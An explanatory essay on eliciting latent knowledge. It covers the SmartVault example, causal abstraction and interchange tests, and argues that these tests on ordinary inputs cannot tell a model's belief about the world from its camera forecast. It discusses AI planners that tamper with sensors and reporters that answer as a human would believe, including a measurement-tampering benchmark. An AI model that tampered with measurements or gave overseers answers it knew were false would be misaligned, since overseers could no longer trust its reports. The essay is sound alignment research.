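# Can causal tests tell a model's belief about the world from its prediction of what a camera will show?

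## What are the two variables, and why does it matter which one has been found?

Eliciting latent knowledge is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to reliably extract facts about the world that a trained neural network may compute but its developers cannot check for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named the problem and introduced its standard example, a network that predicts what a security camera will show. The network has to compute whether the camera will show a diamond, and in doing so it may also compute whether the diamond is really there. These two quantities nearly always have the same value, so someone who finds one of them inside the network can easily mistake it for the other.

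### The SmartVault

The SmartVault in the 2021 report is a building full of sensors and actuators that, in the right combination, can stop even a sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage those actions would produce. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a planner searches many action sequences for one whose footage gets a high predicted rating.

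This design is attractive because nobody needs to understand the actions, many of which are far too complicated for a person to follow. Anyone can see whether a video shows a diamond on a pedestal. But the rating depends only on the footage, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, rates as highly as one that keeps the thief out. If deceiving the camera is easier than protecting the diamond, a search for plans with good-looking footage will tend to find deceptive ones.

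More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think they are worth installing. But they don't want to rely on cameras, partly because a capable enough system may defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because they think it is unstable for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system. A later post from the Alignment Research Center, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, adds that repeatedly hardening the sensors could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

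The alternative starts from the observation that once someone has tampered with the camera, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room. A predictor that still forecasts the footage correctly must therefore have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation. The authors argue that, in this sense, the predictor "knows" the footage is false. They don't define knowledge formally, but use a list of informal signs. One sign is that the computation contains a feature robustly correlated with the fact in question, and that this correlation is causally responsible for the predictor's low loss (the error score that training reduces).

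### Two reporters that give the same answers

One can extract the information by attaching a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The obvious way to train the reporter is to use situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when people are unsure.

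To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues describe both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means the second depends on the first. Each variable comes with the probabilities of its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Together these probabilities determine how probable every combination of values is, so one can fix the observed values and work out the probabilities of the other variables' values.

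In this picture, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, infers the remaining variables, and reads off the second part of the video. The human, who has a different net, sees both parts of the video and the action sequence, infers what must have happened, and uses the relevant variables to answer questions. The authors concede that no real network will be this tidy. They use the Bayes net as a test case because they think a training method that fails even here should not be trusted in messier conditions.

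Two quite different reporters now fit the training data:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the human's. The predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable accordingly.
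- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor. It then computes what a human would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

People label the training data after looking at the video and the actions. Where their labels are right, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same loss, so the data doesn't favour either one. Wrong labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a lower loss than the other reporter.

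Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this informal argument into a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its training objective. They call an agent honest if it answers with the value that is most probable under its own model of the world. If the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will do this. For example, suppose a network learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the labels fit "correct" and "what the engineer would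 say" equally well, and the two differ on code whose bugs the engineer cannot see.

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on what the agent does, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine how the agent arrives at its answers. It also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem of learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its 2021 report, calls this problem the core difficulty.

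### A toy model

For a comparison of tests it helps to reduce the vault to a few variables that are either 0 or 1. The world-state variable D is 1 if the diamond is really in the vault. The tampering variable T is 1 if someone has replaced the camera feed with footage of a diamond. The predicted-observation variable O is 1 if the camera will show a diamond, which happens if the diamond is there or the feed is false:

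O = D or T

The predictor's output Y is its forecast of the footage, so Y = O. All of these are variables inside the predictor, and the toy model assumes that the predictor gets them right. Friedl and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches the agent's best guess. The two are the same if the predictor makes no mistakes, so D can stand for both.

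One more variable, the human-conclusion variable H, is what a human would conclude about the diamond after seeing the footage and the action sequence. Its value depends on how well the tampering is hidden, so H needs two columns.

| (D, T) | What happens | O = Y | H, obvious tampering | H, tampering nobody would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The diamond stays and the camera works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
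| (0, 0) | A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | A thief takes the diamond and the camera shows false footage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | The diamond stays, but the camera shows false footage anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, meaning those without tampering, T = 0 and the formula reduces to O = D. The two variables therefore have the same value at every moment of untampered footage, even in a data set of a million hours. When T = 1, the formula gives O = 1 whatever the value of D. The variables then differ on exactly one of the four inputs, (0, 1), where the diamond has been stolen and false footage hides the theft. They agree on (1, 1), but removing the diamond there would change D and leave the picture the same.

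H is easy to confuse with O, but the human sees the action sequence as well as the picture. If the plan is to hang a photograph in front of the lens, the human will not be fooled. A person who can follow the whole plan will work out where the diamond is, so H equals D. If no human would notice the tampering, the person believes the picture, and H equals O. (Someone who spots the false feed but cannot follow the rest of the plan may be unsure about the diamond; the toy model does not include this case.) The training data that Christiano and colleagues imagine includes some tampering by a weak AI whose attempts are obvious to the evaluators. In those examples, D differs from O but equals H.

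*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) implements a close relative of the toy model in code. It uses short generated programs in which the vault is a list that at first contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each execute a few lines that may alter the list. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents mention a diamond. The diamond's actual presence corresponds to D, and all three measurements being positive corresponds to O. In one example, the protector overwrites the functions that report shine and printed contents, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

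The training data consists of 5,000 trusted programs, on which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40 per cent are real positives and 10 per cent are "fake positives", the counterpart of (0, 1). The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements well into a classifier for the diamond, without the true labels. According to the paper, simple fine-tuning may instead produce a classifier for "all measurements look positive", which is O.

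They also leave out of the validation set the case nearest to (1, 1), programs in which the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. They do so because, for their purposes, a detector of tampering is as useful as a detector of diamonds. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove the incentive to tamper, but it means the benchmark cannot show which detector one has, because among inputs where the camera shows a diamond, "the diamond is there" and "nobody tampered" differ only on (1, 1).

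### What follows from reading the wrong variable

Suppose an overseer finds a variable inside the predictor that is 1 on every recording in which the diamond stayed and 0 on every recording of a theft. All the recordings are ordinary inputs. The overseer concludes that the variable is D, though it is actually O, and installs it as a safety check, so that the system may execute a plan only if the variable is 1.

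A check on O will never block a plan, because the planner already selects plans whose predicted footage shows a diamond, which means O is 1. The overseer wanted a check to catch (0, 1), where the diamond is gone but the footage still shows it. A check on D would block that case, but a check on O lets it through. This is worse than no check if it leads the overseer to approve plans they would otherwise have questioned.

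Mistaking H for D does less damage at first, because a check on H blocks obvious tampering. But the planner can still find tampering that people would not notice. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about reporters, arguing that if training produces the human simulator, the system again has an incentive to tamper wherever tampering would fool a human.

The predictor may also contain no D at all. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, a program picks a smaller number a and checks whether dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes. Most composites fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, always pass. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A program that runs only this test passes both 561 and the prime 563, and never computes which of them is prime. Similarly, a predictor might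 forecast good-looking footage that could have two different causes, without any internal variable that records which one is at work. The post's author knew of no clear example in which two such mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently, but put only about a 20 per cent chance on a general result strong enough to rule the problem out for sensor tampering. The danger for the overseer is that a search procedure that always returns its best candidate for D will return something even when there is no D, and O is a likely choice.

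### Identifying a variable by what it does

The usual tool for finding a variable inside a network is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from the network's activations (the numbers its units take on for a given input). In the vault example, we can't train separate probes for D and O on ordinary inputs, because the two variables have the same labels on those inputs.

More generally, a probe can reach high accuracy by picking up a feature that merely correlates with the intended one, and later layers of the network may never use the information it finds (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a survey of interpretability research). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise distinguishes between all the information one could decode from a representation and the part that downstream computation actually uses.

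*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this gap in vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of vectors called tokens, which had learned to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but replacing those tokens did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The experiments also give a reason not to rely on interventions alone, since an intervention can show that a token affects the prediction without showing what information the token carries.

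The proposal examined here is therefore to identify a variable by its causal role, meaning what sets its value and what its value affects, and to treat decodability as at most a first hint. In the toy model, D and O have different causal roles. O depends on both D and T and determines the output on every input, whereas D has no effect on the output when T is 1.

Christiano and colleagues had already discussed the idea briefly in an appendix on interpretability. Someone looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that represents "human thinks there is a diamond", and they suggest that its relationships to other neurons might reveal this. They were most hopeful about this approach when a single neuron holds the answer, and much less hopeful when the human concept is a complicated function of the network's internals. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly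 detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge") proposes finding the normal reason why the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera, then checking whether the forecast for each new input arises for that reason or another. An interchange test examines a variable's causal role by experiment. It moves an internal value from one run of the network into another and compares the resulting output with the output expected under a hypothesis about the variable.

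## How does an interchange test decide whether a network contains a given variable?

An interchange test compares a network with a hypothesis about what it might be computing. The hypothesis is a much simpler model, with a few named variables and a rule for computing each one. The test checks whether some part of the network plays the role of one of those variables. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and their colleagues have worked on the version described here since 2020. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) gives the current theory, which treats both the network and the hypothesis as causal models.

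### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that sets its value based on the values of other variables. In the vault example, "O = D or T" is the mechanism for O. Causal models can include probabilities, but Geiger and colleagues leave them out because the networks they study are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output.

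An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism alone. Take a model that adds three numbers x, y and z in two steps:

S₁ = x + y

w = z

S₂ = S₁ + w

On the input (1, 2, 3), S₁ is 3, w is 3 and the output S₂ is 6. If we intervene and set S₁ to 9, the output becomes 12, while x and y stay at 1 and 2. No ordinary input could produce this state, since 1 + 2 is not 9. S₁ normally changes only when x or y changes, so setting it directly shows how S₁ affects the output on its own.

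A neural network is a causal model in this sense. Each unit is a variable, and its mechanism is the arithmetic that computes its activation from the units before it. Feeding in an input is an intervention on the input units. Unlike scientists who study the weather or the brain, researchers who study networks can measure and set every variable exactly. They therefore know all the causal facts about single units, but there are too many for anyone to see from them what the network is doing. The task is to find a simple model that summarises these facts correctly.

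### One test, step by step

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with an imaginary network that takes three digits and always outputs their sum. Its correct answers don't reveal how it adds. It might add x and y first, or y and z first, or all three at once. The hypothesis is the two-step model above, together with a claim about location, namely that a certain group of units, L₁, holds S₁. The test then goes as follows:

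1. Run the network on the base, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at L₁. (The output here is 15, but the test doesn't need it.)
3. Run the base again, and when the computation reaches L₁, overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones.
4. Let the network finish. The later units work as usual, with the source's activations at L₁ and the base's activations everywhere else at that stage.
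5. Make the same swap in the simple model. On the source, S₁ is 4 + 5 = 9. Putting 9 into the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12.
6. Compare the two outputs. If the network also outputs 12, it passes this test.

The swap carries over whatever L₁ happens to hold, so different contents should lead to different outputs. If L₁ held only x, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete sum, the output would be 15. However, this particular pair of inputs cannot distinguish x + y from x + z or y + z. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so carrying over any two of them adds 6. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the same test with (1, 3, 5) as the base, which works better:

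| What L₁ holds | Output, base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Output, base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 9 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

With the second pair, only x + y leads to 14. Even this pair cannot distinguish x from y + z. A test can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different outputs for the chosen inputs.

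### From one match to a causal abstraction

The Stanford AI Lab post accordingly calls a single match "a piece of evidence", and requires agreement on all inputs before concluding that L₁ plays the role of S₁. With three digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. Write N for the network and M for the simple model. The requirement is that, for every base b and source s,

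N(b, with L₁ taken from s) = M(b, with S₁ taken from s)

If this equation holds, and the corresponding one holds for w and its own group of units L₂, then M is a constructive abstraction of N, the kind of causal abstraction that matters here.

The general definition needs an alignment map, which says what in the network stands for what in the simple model. The map has two parts. For each variable X of the simple model, it picks out a group of units Π_X. The groups must not overlap, and the map ignores any units left over. It also supplies a function π_X that converts the activations of the group into a value of X. Together these functions translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the simple model, a translation usually written τ. They also translate an intervention i on the network, such as "set L₁ to these activations", into an intervention ω(i) on the simple model,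 such as "set S₁ to 9". M is a constructive abstraction of N under this map if, for every intervention i that the map can translate,

τ(N after i) = M after ω(i)

If we intervene on the network and then translate the result, we must get the same result as if we translate the intervention and then carry it out on the simple model. In the example, i feeds in (1, 2, 3) and sets L₁ to its activations from (4, 5, 6). Both methods should give S₁ = 9, w = 3 and S₂ = 12.

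The simple model can leave out much of the network's detail. Many different patterns of activation at L₁ may all count as S₁ = 9, and the network may connect every unit to every unit in the next layer while the simple model has only a few arrows. Omitting this detail makes the abstraction useful, but it also means that "the network contains S₁" is always a claim relative to some alignment map, and the same network can pass the test under one map and fail it under another.

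Geiger and colleagues build the functions π_X from ordinary runs instead of writing them out by hand. If the input (4, 5, 6) produces certain activations at L₁, and the simple model gives S₁ = 9 on the same input, then the function maps those activations to 9. If two inputs produce the same activations at L₁ but different values of S₁, no such function exists and the hypothesis fails for that location. The construction requires the tester to know the value the simple model gives S₁ on each source, and it leaves the function undefined for activations that no input produces.

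### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation for every pair, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tests that the network passes:

IIA = (1 / |P|) × Σ 1[N(b, with L₁ taken from s) = M(b, with S₁ taken from s)]

Here the sum is over all pairs (b, s) in the set P, and 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. In the 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues define IIA more generally as an expected value over a distribution of interventions. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap leaves the network's activations unchanged and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. With different sources IIA is a stricter measure, and a network that answers every ordinary input correctly can still have a low IIA.

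The score depends heavily on which pairs go into P. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (2, 1, 6). S₁ is 3 for both, so the simple model predicts that the output will stay at 6. A group of units with no connection to the output would pass this test. If P consisted mostly of such pairs, nearly every location would get a high score.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues dealt with this by singling out "impactful" pairs, on which the swap changes the simple model's output. They studied BERT, a language model they had trained to judge how two sentences are logically related, for instance whether the first entails the second. They took 1,000 examples and tested all million ordered pairs. They reported the largest subset of examples within which every swap produced the output the simple model predicted and at least one swap was impactful, rather than an average. For most of the intermediate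 variables they tried, BERT matched the simple model on a substantial subset. An older type of network, which got 46 per cent of the test examples right compared with BERT's 88 per cent, matched it on much smaller subsets.

Another limit of IIA is that it compares only the two models' outputs, while the definition of causal abstraction requires all their variables to agree after an intervention. A researcher who signs as Erik points out, in a comparison of testing methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, that a simple model can therefore contain invented variables and still score 100 per cent, provided they don't affect the output. A perfect score does imply an abstraction if the simple model has only one intermediate variable.

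With several intermediate variables, the tester should also swap more than one at a time, taking S₁ from one source and w from another. Erik and his collaborators constructed a network for which single swaps are not enough. It computes the same thing in several copies and outputs the majority result. Replacing one copy never changes the output, so an explanation that gives the copies quite different jobs can pass every single-swap test. Swapping several copies at once shows that the explanation is wrong. The early papers allowed swapping only one variable at a time, but the 2025 definition allows any number.

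### Variables that lie along a direction

So far L₁ has been a group of whole units. But a single unit often helps represent several things, in which case no group of units holds exactly one variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem in a network with only two hidden units. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. The hidden layer rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if the two hidden activations sum to more than 1.8.

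We use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the answer from "false" to "true". The hidden activations are about (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. If we assume that the first unit holds p and swap it, we get (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The test fails because each unit holds a mixture of p and q. If we first undo the rotation, the two points become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which we rotate back to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, so the answer is "true", as predicted. The network therefore does contain p, along a direction that runs diagonally across the two units.

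In real networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance. The method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds one by gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small adjustments that also trains the networks themselves. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k. The search then looks for k mutually perpendicular directions in the layer's activations to stand for the variable. If these directions form the rows of a matrix R, and the layer's activations are h_b on the base and h_s on the source, the swap is

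h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

This replaces the base's values along the k directions with the source's and leaves all the other directions as they were. The search adjusts R to minimise

loss = Σ CE(N(b, with the directions R taken from s), M(b, with S₁ taken from s))

where the sum goes over pairs of inputs and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network's output probabilities are from the target. The target is the output of the simple model after the same swap. The network and the simple model both stay fixed throughout, so the search changes only the alignment map.

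The main experiment used a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural hypothesis is that the network first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. DAS found directions in the first hidden layer with an IIA of up to 1.00, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. A search through groups of whole units in that layer reached only 0.60. For a rival model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, DAS never scored above 0.55. These scores come from the same data used in the search. The search also picks whatever directions make the tests pass, and with very large hidden layers it could raise the score even on untrained networks.

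A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. The 2025 theory allows any reversible transformation of the activations, and Geiger and colleagues deliberately don't assume that a network's features lie along straight directions. They cite work on simple recurrent networks whose features don't, so a rotation would miss those features.

### What the test adds to a probe

A probe trained on L₁ might recover x + y perfectly even if the later layers never use it. The probe checks only what determines the variable's value, not what that value changes later in the network. Geiger and colleagues compared probes with interchange tests on BERT in a 2021 paper. For the logical relation between the grammatical objects of the two sentences, probes succeeded at nearly every location tested, while interchange tests succeeded at only a few.

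An interchange test checks both the input side and the output side of S₁. We can check the input side by keeping the base at (1, 2, 3) and varying the source. The sources (4, 5, 6), (8, 1, 0) and (0, 9, 2) all have S₁ = 9, so swapping in L₁ from any of them should give 12. If L₁ also passed on the source's third number, the outputs would differ. We can check the output side by keeping the source and varying the base. A 9 at L₁ should give 12 on the base (1, 2, 3), 9 on (7, 7, 0) and 17 on (0, 0, 8), because the network should add it to the base's third number. A probe could at most confirm that L₁ has the right contents for each source.

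The two checks are not independent, however, because the tester sees what L₁ holds only through its effect on the output. If nothing at L₁ can change the output on a given base, the tester learns nothing about what L₁ holds from a swap on that base.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Its weakness is the opposite of probing's, because it tests only how activations affect the output. Geiger and colleagues note that steering may act on activations that are the same for every possible input. Changing them can alter the behaviour, but an interchange test there would have no effect, because the source and base inputs produce the same activations. They therefore hold that passing interchange tests implies an ability to control the network, but not the reverse.

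A linear probe can identify directions in the activations, and an interchange test can then show whether the network uses them as the simple model requires.

### What a pass licenses

According to the 2021 paper, passing the test on all inputs shows what information a location encodes and what role that information plays. In the adding example, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that L₁ encodes x + y, and that the network combines this sum with z to get the answer. They would also conclude that L₁ doesn't causally represent z, even if its activations correlate with z. If only some inputs pass, the conclusion holds only for those inputs.

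L₁ can encode x + y even if the network hasn't computed the sum by that point. Suppose L₁ stores x and y separately, and the network adds them later. Swapping L₁ then carries over both numbers, so the output is the same as if it had carried over their sum, and the network passes every test for S₁. This fits the formal definition, because the function π can do the addition.

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word. Using DAS, they found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But when they searched within the matching directions, they found a part that held only the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that what looked like a record of entailment was a "data structure" containing the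 two words. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same check scored about 0.51, so there the match between two objects was a variable in its own right. Testing whether a network has computed a variable therefore requires this second check as well.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the three-number example on a real network by training GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. They used DAS on each layer to test seven simple models, one for each number, the sum of each pair and the complete sum. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In between, x + y scored better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and cannot use z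 while it processes y. But they found no layer that held x + y for all inputs. They suggest that the network represents different quantities on different inputs, and propose combining several simple models to describe it.

The model for the complete sum scored 100 per cent at every layer, even in early layers, before the network had added anything. Its only intermediate variable is the final answer, so any set of directions that carries all the relevant information about the input will pass the test. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They conclude from its score only that the directions they swapped were enough to carry the input's full effect on the output.

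Geiger and colleagues have made more qualified claims over time. In 2023, they wrote that the network comparing pairs of objects truly implements the symbolic algorithm. In their 2025 theory, they treat a proposed way of dividing a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, and faithfulness as a matter of degree. How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, and they suggest that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input. A score of 100 per cent means that the simple model predicted the output correctly for every swap tested, under one alignment map and one choice of inputs. Erik expects that explanations accepted by this method, or by any of the others he compares, can fail on inputs unlike those used to test them.

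## Do the two variables pass exactly the same tests on ordinary inputs?

In the adding example, one pair of inputs could not distinguish x + y from x + z, but the tester could solve the problem by choosing a better pair. An overseer who has only ordinary recordings of the vault cannot do this, because every interchange test on ordinary inputs has the same expected result for D as for O as long as the camera forecast is the network's only output.

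### The proof

In one simple model, M_D, the input determines D and D determines the output, so Y = D. In another, M_O, the input determines O and O determines the output, so Y = O. D(s), O(s) and T(s) denote the values of the variables on an input s.

1. Swapping D from a source s into a base b makes M_D output D(s). The base has no further influence, because D alone fixes Y.
2. Swapping O from s into b makes M_O output O(s), for the same reason.
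3. O(s) = D(s) or T(s). On an ordinary source T(s) = 0, so O(s) = D(s).

The two models therefore predict the same output for every pair of ordinary inputs. The network's output after a swap doesn't depend on whether we are testing for D or O, so it passes the same tests for both. This makes the IIA the same for both variables, whatever the network, location and alignment map. Distributed alignment search can't tell them apart either, because its loss uses the same targets for both. A search for D and a search for O that start from the same point end at the same directions.

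The full rule, Y = D or T, includes tampering, which M_D ignores, but it does no better than M_D on ordinary inputs. If we swap in D and leave T at its base value, the full rule predicts D(s) or T(b), which equals D(s) because T(b) = 0 on an ordinary base. The human-conclusion variable H also equals D whenever T = 0, so it gets the same score as the other two.

On ordinary inputs, M_D and M_O are therefore the same model with different names for the middle variable. Geiger and colleagues prove that if someone redescribes all the variables of a causal model in a reversible way, the new model responds to matching interventions exactly as the old one did. Renaming a variable is the simplest example, though the theorem matters mainly for redescriptions such as rotations.

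The proof also implies that a score of 100 per cent for D shows only that the swapped directions carry the input's full effect on the camera forecast. This is because M_O is the vault's version of Pîslar and colleagues' trivial model, and M_D makes the same predictions as M_O on ordinary inputs.

The order of two locations in the network doesn't settle whether the earlier one holds D and the later one O. D is a cause of O, so it should come earlier, and swaps can show that one location affects another and not the reverse. But a network that computes the camera forecast early and copies it to a later layer would give the same results, with O in both locations.

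*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a similar case, in which a causal model has two inputs that are always equal but only one determines the output. Under the formal definition, a simpler model in which the other input determines the output still counts as a valid causal abstraction. The mistake shows only on a new input where the two differ. A commenter suggested that such an explanation should state the condition that the inputs are equal. The author replied that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. In the vault, the condition is T = 0. An overseer who accepts this condition has a variable that is guaranteed to match D only when nobody tampers, and in those cases the camera already gives the right answer.

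### Why more recordings do not help

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, treat a mechanism as a table with one entry for each combination of its causes' values. The table for O has four entries. Ordinary recordings fill in the two with T = 0 and leave the other two open, so four rules fit the data equally well:

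| Rule for O | (D, T) = (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D or T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D and not T | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one of D and T | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More ordinary recordings would only fill in the same two entries again. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that a method learning from such data, however much it has, has a worst-case expected error of at least half the largest disagreement between two rules that fit the data, because no guess can be close to two rules that are far apart. If we count the four columns equally, "D or T" and "D and not T" disagree on half of them, so no method can guarantee an expected error below one quarter.

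Their experiments show the same problem in trained networks. They used images of coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases.

Their theorem is about learning from observation, whereas interchange tests are interventions, which can often distinguish models that observation cannot. Khanzadeh and colleagues call an intervention on which two hypotheses disagree a separating query. But the proof above shows that no swap between ordinary inputs is a separating query for D and O.

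Evidence may narrow the hypotheses down to an equivalence class even when it can't narrow them down to one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart given the available interactions with the model. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is the same for every hypothesis in the class but differs between classes. The output after an ordinary swap is identifiable in this sense, because D, O and H all lead to the same prediction. The variable's value during a hidden theft is not identifiable, because D would be 0 and O would be 1.

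Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. You can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet. They add that if sentiment and topic always change together in a collection of texts, a method that learns from those changes will not recover either one separately.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several algorithms matched one network causally, and one algorithm matched several subspaces of a network's activations. Both can happen in the vault. If a predictor holds D in one place and O in another, each place passes the tests for both variables on ordinary inputs. The paper also discusses whether an explanation has to be unique. The choice between two explanations hardly matters if they agree wherever anyone will use them, but an overseer who wants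 to block hidden thefts has to choose between D and O.

### A scale under the pedestal

The proof relies on the camera forecast being the only output. D affects Y only through O, so any effect of swapping D can also be produced by swapping O. If there is a second output, D can affect it without going through O.

Suppose there is a scale under the pedestal, and the predictor has to forecast its reading as well. Write C for the camera forecast and W for the scale forecast, each of which is 1 if it indicates a diamond. Assume for now that nobody can fool the scale:

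C = O = D or T

W = D

On ordinary inputs the two readings always agree, so the recordings still contain no case where D and O differ. Swaps between them do distinguish the two variables:

| Base | Source | (C, W) after swapping D | (C, W) after swapping O |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A thief takes it | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A thief takes it | The diamond stays | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Swapping D changes both the camera forecast and the scale forecast, while swapping O changes only the camera forecast, because the scale forecast still comes from the base's D. If the diamond stays in the base recording and is stolen in the source recording, swapping O should make the network forecast an empty pedestal on camera and a diamond's weight on the scale. A human can score these tests knowing only whether the diamond stayed in each of the two ordinary recordings.

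As in the adding example, the score depends on the choice of pairs. Suppose a location holds O, but the tester scores it as if it held D and counts a test as passed only if both forecasts match. The location passes exactly when base and source have the same value of D. If half the recordings contain a theft, its IIA is 50 per cent. If only 1 in 100 does, base and source agree in about 98 per cent of pairs, so the location scores about 98 per cent despite holding the wrong variable. The tester should separately report the score on pairs with different values of D.

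The test creates a combination of D and O that no ordinary input produces. Taking O from a recording of a theft and D from one where the diamond stayed gives D = 1 and O = 0. No input in the toy model can produce this, even with tampering, because O = D or T. The opposite swap gives D = 0 and O = 1, which otherwise occurs only when false footage hides a theft. The tester can therefore examine a state that resembles tampering without any recordings of tampering. However, training has not prepared the later layers for such states, so their response may be an artefact.

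### What all the sensors would show

A location that passes the two-sensor test for D doesn't hold O, but it may hold something other than D that the tester never considered. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure uses separating queries to discard hypotheses until no allowed intervention can separate those that remain. It then certifies that the remaining hypotheses agree with the true system on every allowed intervention, but the guarantee holds only if the true system was on the original list. In one of their experiments, networks bypassed a unit that every hypothesis on the list relied on, so certificates could be void without warning. Twenty extra random interventions detected 69 per cent of the void certificates.

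In the vault, the missing hypothesis is that a wider observation variable, O*, fixes both forecasts. Let O* be 1 if all the sensors together would indicate a diamond. Under this hypothesis, swapping O* changes both forecasts, just as swapping D does. On ordinary inputs O*(s) = D(s), so the O* and D hypotheses give the same prediction for every pair, and the relabelling proof applies again.

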